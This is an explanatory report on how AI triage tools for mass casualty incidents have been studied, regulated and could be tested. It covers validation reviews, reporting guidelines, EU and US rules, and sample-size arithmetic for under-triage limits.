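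DARPA's In the Moment programme goes further and studies whether people would let an algorithm make hard decisions such as battlefield triage, and whether they would do so more readily if its priorities matched their own. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an attempt to give a model such priorities through written instructions. One prompt for military triage encourages the model to break a rule when following it would lead to a worse result. Another tells it to ignore personal relationships, group membership and social status.

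Steering a model in this way does not test whether medics would hand decisions to it, and their willingness to do so would not show that delegating is wise. Suppose a model applies the same rule as a medic, that a man with a deep abdominal wound should not be tagged green merely because he can walk. If the camera misses the wound, the shared rule does not help him, and the medic may be less inclined to check a model that seems to match their own judgment. A useful delegation study would therefore record which cases medics hand over and whether the model gets them right.

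None of these trials, reviews or simulations documents the use of AI triage in a real mass casualty incident. A low-risk first step, based on the Swedish control group, could be for software to record a tag for each casualty without showing it to anyone while crews work as usual. Researchers could then compare both sets of tags with the hospital records. That would show whether the AI would have found people the crews missed, but not whether the crews would have followed its advice.

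## The evidence that reviewers and regulators ask for, 2022 to 2026

No reporting guideline or law that applies to AI triage sets a limit on how many urgent casualties a tool may miss. The guidelines cover how researchers describe what they did, while the laws require developers to show that a system is accurate enough for its purpose. Whoever tests a tool therefore has to choose the limit and work out how many urgent casualties the test needs, which is more than most disasters produce.

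### How researchers have checked disaster AI

Peralta, Msheik and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Disaster Medicine*, searched four databases up to 31 January 2026 and included 168 studies. They counted optimisation and rule-based decision support as AI, along with machine learning. The table shows how researchers checked the systems in those studies.

| Kind of check | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
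| Internal experiments | 57 | 33.9% |
| None, or none reported | 34 | 20.2% |
| Simulation | 31 | 18.5% |
| Past records or datasets | 19 | 11.3% |
| External data or real cases | 13 | 7.7% |
| Concept or prototype only | 8 | 4.8% |
| Prospective, in real use | 2 | 1.2% |
| With users | 2 | 1.2% |
| Pilot | 1 | 0.6% |

The two prospective studies that Peralta and colleagues cite are a 2015 pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft in major incidents and a 2025 qualitative study of a communication system for triage, positioning and documentation. Judging by their titles, neither measured how often an AI system put casualties in the wrong category. The review also cites both as examples of external validation, so the 13 externally validated studies and the 2 prospective ones may overlap.

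Only ten of the 168 studies concerned mass casualty incidents (MCIs), and these mostly relied on simulation or past records. Some were not about sorting casualties, such as a 2013 model of where a large hospital would run short of capacity after a disaster with many burns. The review excluded military-only work without health care relevance, so it may have missed some battlefield systems.

### What the reporting guidelines require

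The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they build or test a prediction model, which is software that estimates a patient's risk from their data. Several items correspond to faults in the triage studies described earlier.

| What researchers should report | What this means for a triage tool |
|---|---|
| The outcome, its time limit, and whether the people who judged it were blinded | Whether "urgent" means a chest tube within 2 hours or 12, and whether the assessors had seen the tool's tags |
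| Treatments patients had received, and how the analysis handled them | Whether the software could infer urgency from a breathing tube that a doctor had already inserted |
| When and how each input was measured | Whether the pulse dates from minute five or from arrival at hospital |
| Missing data | Whether the analysis dropped casualties whose breathing nobody had counted |
| How the cut-off was chosen | Whether the developer fixed it before seeing the test results |
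| Differences between the development and test data | Whether a tool built on falls at home faced gunshot wounds |
| Confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | The uncertainty in the miss rate among truly red casualties, and among children |
| How to handle poor or missing inputs in use | What the tool does when the oxygen sensor fails |

The checklist also covers whether other researchers can get the analysis code. Readers could use the code to find out why two nearly identical British protocols scored so differently on the same records.

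A study could satisfy all 27 checklist items and still describe a dangerous tool. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a way to appraise quality, and that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A developer who advertises a validated triage tool should therefore specify the patients, place and cut-off that the validation covers.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, cover the next step, small studies in which AI advice affects the care of real patients. Their guideline, DECIDE-AI, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. For a phone that shows medics a tag for each casualty, researchers would have to report:

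- who the medics were and how much training they had
- the software version, and any changes during the study
- what the screen showed, and who made the final decision
- how often medics used the tool, and when and why they departed from its advice
- significant errors, their causes, and whether anyone could correct them
- how medics' performance changed with practice

Most of these items concern the people using the software. In the Swedish dispatch trial, dispatchers reduced the software's benefit by overriding advice that was usually right.

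Two of the guideline's choices suit disasters less well. Vasey and colleagues make a comparison group optional, partly because researchers can often learn from earlier data how staff perform without AI. Such data barely exist for disasters. The California rail crash, one of the best-documented cases, had two truly red passengers. An early study of disaster AI therefore needs its own comparison group more than most hospital studies do. The guideline also omits users' trust in the system because there is no accepted way to measure it, though the item on departures from the AI's advice partly fills this gap.

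Researchers may not follow the DECIDE-AI guideline. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, scored 19 early clinical studies of AI for glaucoma. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones, and none cited DECIDE-AI. Nine of the 19 were published before the guideline, so the scores reflect what researchers leave out by default more than how they respond to it.

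### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act classes AI for emergency patient triage as high-risk, so developers may sell it but must meet extra requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe two ways a triage tool can fall into this class. A tool that counts as a medical device is high-risk if it meets the Act's conditions for regulated products, chiefly that an independent body must assess it before sale. Any other triage tool is high-risk because the Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses.

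Most tools that read a casualty's signs and recommend a category would probably take the device route. EU device law covers software intended for diagnosis, monitoring or prediction, and puts software that informs decisions in its strictest class if a wrong decision could cause death. The Commission's example of a triage tool that takes the other route is software that prioritises emergency department patients without any clinical assessment.

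Leaving the final decision to a person does not exempt a tool from being classed as high-risk. The European Commission puts software that flags life-threatening calls in that category even when a human call-taker decides what to do. The Commission does exempt a system that uses data from robots, drones and responders to show a commander where casualties are and their body temperature, because it only organises facts. The Commission repeats this example on its *Essential Services* page.

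The phone display in DARPA's 2026 finals also rated casualties as urgent or not, so a European fire service that bought it could not rely on the exemption. A display that showed only "severe bleeding detected" would be harder to classify, because severe bleeding is both an observation and, in DARPA's scheme, the definition of urgent. Purely military systems fall outside the Act.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Its examples could therefore change.

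Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and use data that represent the intended setting. Such data will be hard to get for disasters. A developer who trained a triage tool for bombings on the UK trauma registry, for example, would have very few blast injuries to learn from. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* also lists independent assessment among the duties, but this applies to the device route. Developers of triage tools on the other route assess their own compliance.

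These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service that starts using a triage tool in 2027 might therefore run it for about three years before the AI Act's duties apply, though device law applies in the meantime.

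The Act requires a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose but sets no error limit. The developer must state the accuracy level in the instructions. These requirements don't specify a denominator for the under-triage rate, so a developer could choose the one that gives the lowest rate. The amending regulation requires the Commission to request technical standards from Europe's standards bodies without undue delay, and those standards could eventually specify how to measure accuracy.

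### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from medical-device rules, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information about the patient, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

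A drone that extracts a heart rate from video fails the first condition. Software that suggests a START category from typed findings might meet it, but a medic with less than a minute per casualty can hardly review the reasoning. The FDA's 2022 guidance put software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption for a similar reason. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, but the four statutory conditions did not change. The exemption also covers advice to health professionals, which poses a problem for tools meant for police officers or firefighters.

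Triage software outside the exemption is a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence that it works as intended. Neither the four conditions nor the guidance on them includes a maximum under-triage rate.

### How many urgent casualties a test needs

Suppose a tester adopts the traditional 5% limit on under-triage and applies it to truly urgent casualties. If a tool misses a share *u* of them, the chance that it finds all *n* in a test is

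chance of a perfect score = (1 − *u*)ⁿ

With *u* = 5% and *n* = 59, the chance of a perfect score is 4.8%, so a perfect score on 59 urgent casualties shows with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%. With 20 urgent casualties, a perfect score only rules out miss rates above 14% at the same confidence. In a scene like the 54-casualty final, about five people would be urgent at the average rate for real incidents, and a perfect score would only rule out miss rates above 45%.

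These figures use a one-sided limit, which suits the question of whether a tool is too dangerous. A tester who reports the usual two-sided 95% interval needs 72 urgent casualties. Only urgent casualties count towards either total, so if 10% of the casualties in a test are urgent, the one-sided limit requires about 590 people.

Demanding a perfect score also rejects many good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 2% would find all 59 cases only 30% of the time. Allowing a few misses in a larger test is fairer.

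| Misses allowed | Urgent casualties needed to show under 5% | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% |

The tester has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. A developer who fails with one miss in 59 and then adds casualties until the numbers improve has more chances to pass than the table is calculated for.

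The table also treats each casualty as independent, but people hurt in the same incident share the same smoke, weather and crews. If each incident has *m* urgent casualties and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With ten urgent casualties per incident and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the required sample from 59 urgent casualties to 112. Testing 112 casualties from 11 incidents gives much better evidence than testing 112 from one.

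Errors in the reference standard matter even more, because a larger test does not remove them. If 10% of the people labelled urgent were not really urgent, a perfect tool would seem to miss 10% and could never show a miss rate below 5%. Such errors are likely, because the two specialists who tagged the written cases for the GPT-4 study disagreed on 12% of them.

### Subgroups

A model can have an acceptable under-triage rate on average but a dangerously high one for the most urgent patients. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested a language model on 10,030 emergency department cases. It under-triaged 13.1% of all patients, but 67.1% of those who belonged in the most urgent level. The rate was 14.2% for trauma complaints and 26.3% for acute neurological complaints, which can follow a head injury.

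A test needs enough urgent casualties in each patient group to measure the tool's miss rate for that group. If a tool finds all 60 urgent casualties in a test and six of them are children, its miss rate for children could still be as high as 39%. To show a miss rate below 5% for each of four groups (children, adults under 65, older people and blast victims), a tester needs at least 59 urgent casualties per group, or 236 in all, and the tool must find every one. A tool that truly misses 1% in every group would do that only 9% of the time, so the tester should plan for larger groups and allow some misses in each.

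Few disasters could supply these numbers. A tester could reasonably require proof that a tool works for the groups it is most likely to fail, such as older people, and restrict its use where there is little evidence. A tool without enough data on children would then not tag them.

### Comparing a tool with medics

The 5% limit may also be unrealistic. The most sensitive of the ten protocols tested on the UK registry missed 30% of the truly red younger adults, so the limit would rule out all ten in that group. A more practical test is whether a tool does at least as well as medics using a protocol.

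A non-inferiority test does this by setting a margin, the largest amount by which the tool may be worse. If the margin is 5 percentage points and medics miss 20% of urgent casualties, the tool passes when the data show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 25%. If *a* and *b* are the true miss rates of the tool and the medics and *δ* is the margin, each arm needs roughly

*n* = 6.18 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*δ* + *b* − *a*)²

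urgent casualties for an 80% chance of success. The table assumes that medics miss 20%, the average for people who use START.

| Tool's true miss rate | Urgent casualties per arm, 5-point margin | Urgent casualties per arm, 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 792 | 198 |
| 15% | 178 | 79 |
| 10% | 69 | 39 |

Showing that a tool is about as good as medics takes a very large test, while showing that it is much better can take a much smaller one. The test needs fewer casualties if medics and the tool assess the same ones and tend to miss the same people. If they each miss 20% of urgent casualties and disagree on 16%, the tester needs 396 casualties in total instead of 792 in each arm.

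A small study that finds no significant difference has not shown non-inferiority. If medics miss four of 20 urgent casualties and the tool misses six of another 20, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the tool's miss rate could also be about 32 percentage points higher.

The margin is a judgement about how many extra missed people are acceptable in return for some other benefit. A tool that reaches casualties ten minutes before any medic might justify a margin of 10 points, but one that only saves typing would not justify any. A tester also has to limit the number of red tags, so that a developer cannot pass by lowering the cut-off.

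### A staged test programme

Testing in stages keeps bad tools away from casualties and saves data from real disasters, the scarcest kind, for tools that have passed the earlier stages. Before each stage, the tester should fix the software version, the cut-off, the reference standard and the result that would end the programme. The stages below apply this approach to the evidence described so far.

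The first stage uses trauma records from a region that supplied no training data. The tester runs the tool and published code for START and other protocols on the first vital signs recorded before hospital, with some deliberately removed. Subgroups should be checked at this stage because the records include hundreds of truly red patients. The programme should stop if, with the same number of red tags, the tool misses more truly red patients than the best protocol, either overall or in any major subgroup. Failure at this stage does little harm, and the developer can retrain the tool and test it again on records it has not seen.

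The next step is to test the tool for erratic behaviour with written cases that leave out facts, include irrelevant ones and change the order. Each case should be run many times. For a robot, recorded sensor data with smoke and dropouts would serve the same purpose. The tester should stop if the same description gets both red and black tags, if the tool treats an unmeasured sign as normal, or if a short program that applies START to the same facts does as well. Passing is weak evidence, because a tool can be consistently wrong. When Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times each, a version of the model with added rules gave each case the same urgency level every time. Across the 10,030 cases, that version under-triaged 29.8% of patients, more than twice the rate of the plainer version.

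The third stage is a live exercise that randomly assigns crews to work with the tool or with only their usual protocol. Casualties should get worse on a schedule, and the main result should be the share of urgent casualties treated in time. The tester should also plant some wrong tags to see whether medics catch them. The programme should stop if, compared with crews without the tool, crews with it treat fewer urgent casualties in time or pass by wrongly tagged people more often.

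Exercises need more runs than organisers usually plan. With 12 urgent casualties per run, ten runs in each arm give 120 casualties, but because outcomes within a run are similar (*ρ* = 0.1), these are equivalent to only about 57 independent casualties. Each arm needs about 72 to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share treated in time. An exercise with one or two runs per arm can reveal a confusing display or a flat battery, but it can't reliably detect a moderate increase in that share.

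In the fourth stage, the tool runs silently at real incidents, which Vasey and colleagues call shadow mode. Assessors later judge patients' urgency from hospital records, without seeing the tags assigned by the tool or the crews, which gives the paired comparison described above. This stage suits software that uses data crews already collect. Drones cannot run silently, because crews see them and have to share the airspace with them.

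The main difficulty is collecting enough cases. It would take about three attacks on the scale of the 2005 London bombings to produce 59 truly urgent casualties, so ambulance services in several countries would have to pool their data in one format. They could also include data from brief ambulance shortages, as the Swedish trial did, although a tool that works with three patients may not work with 60.

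The tester should stop if the urgent casualties that only the crews found clearly outnumber those that only the tool found. A casualty the tool did not tag should count as one it missed. Otherwise, downtime like that in Copenhagen would not affect the result.

Crews see the tool's tags only in the last stage, at first in a few services where someone rechecks every casualty. DECIDE-AI applies from this point, and the incidents at which the tool is switched on should still be chosen at random. After any significant software update, the new version should be tested again on the records and written cases.

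A stopping rule can use the same arithmetic as the earlier tests. If the limit on the miss rate is 5%, crews should switch the tool off after four misses among the first 20 urgent casualties, or seven among the first 60, because a tool within the limit would miss at least that many less than 3% of the time at each check. But a tool that missed 10% would reach four misses in the first 20 only 13% of the time, so reviewers should investigate every death that follows a miss without waiting for the fourth.
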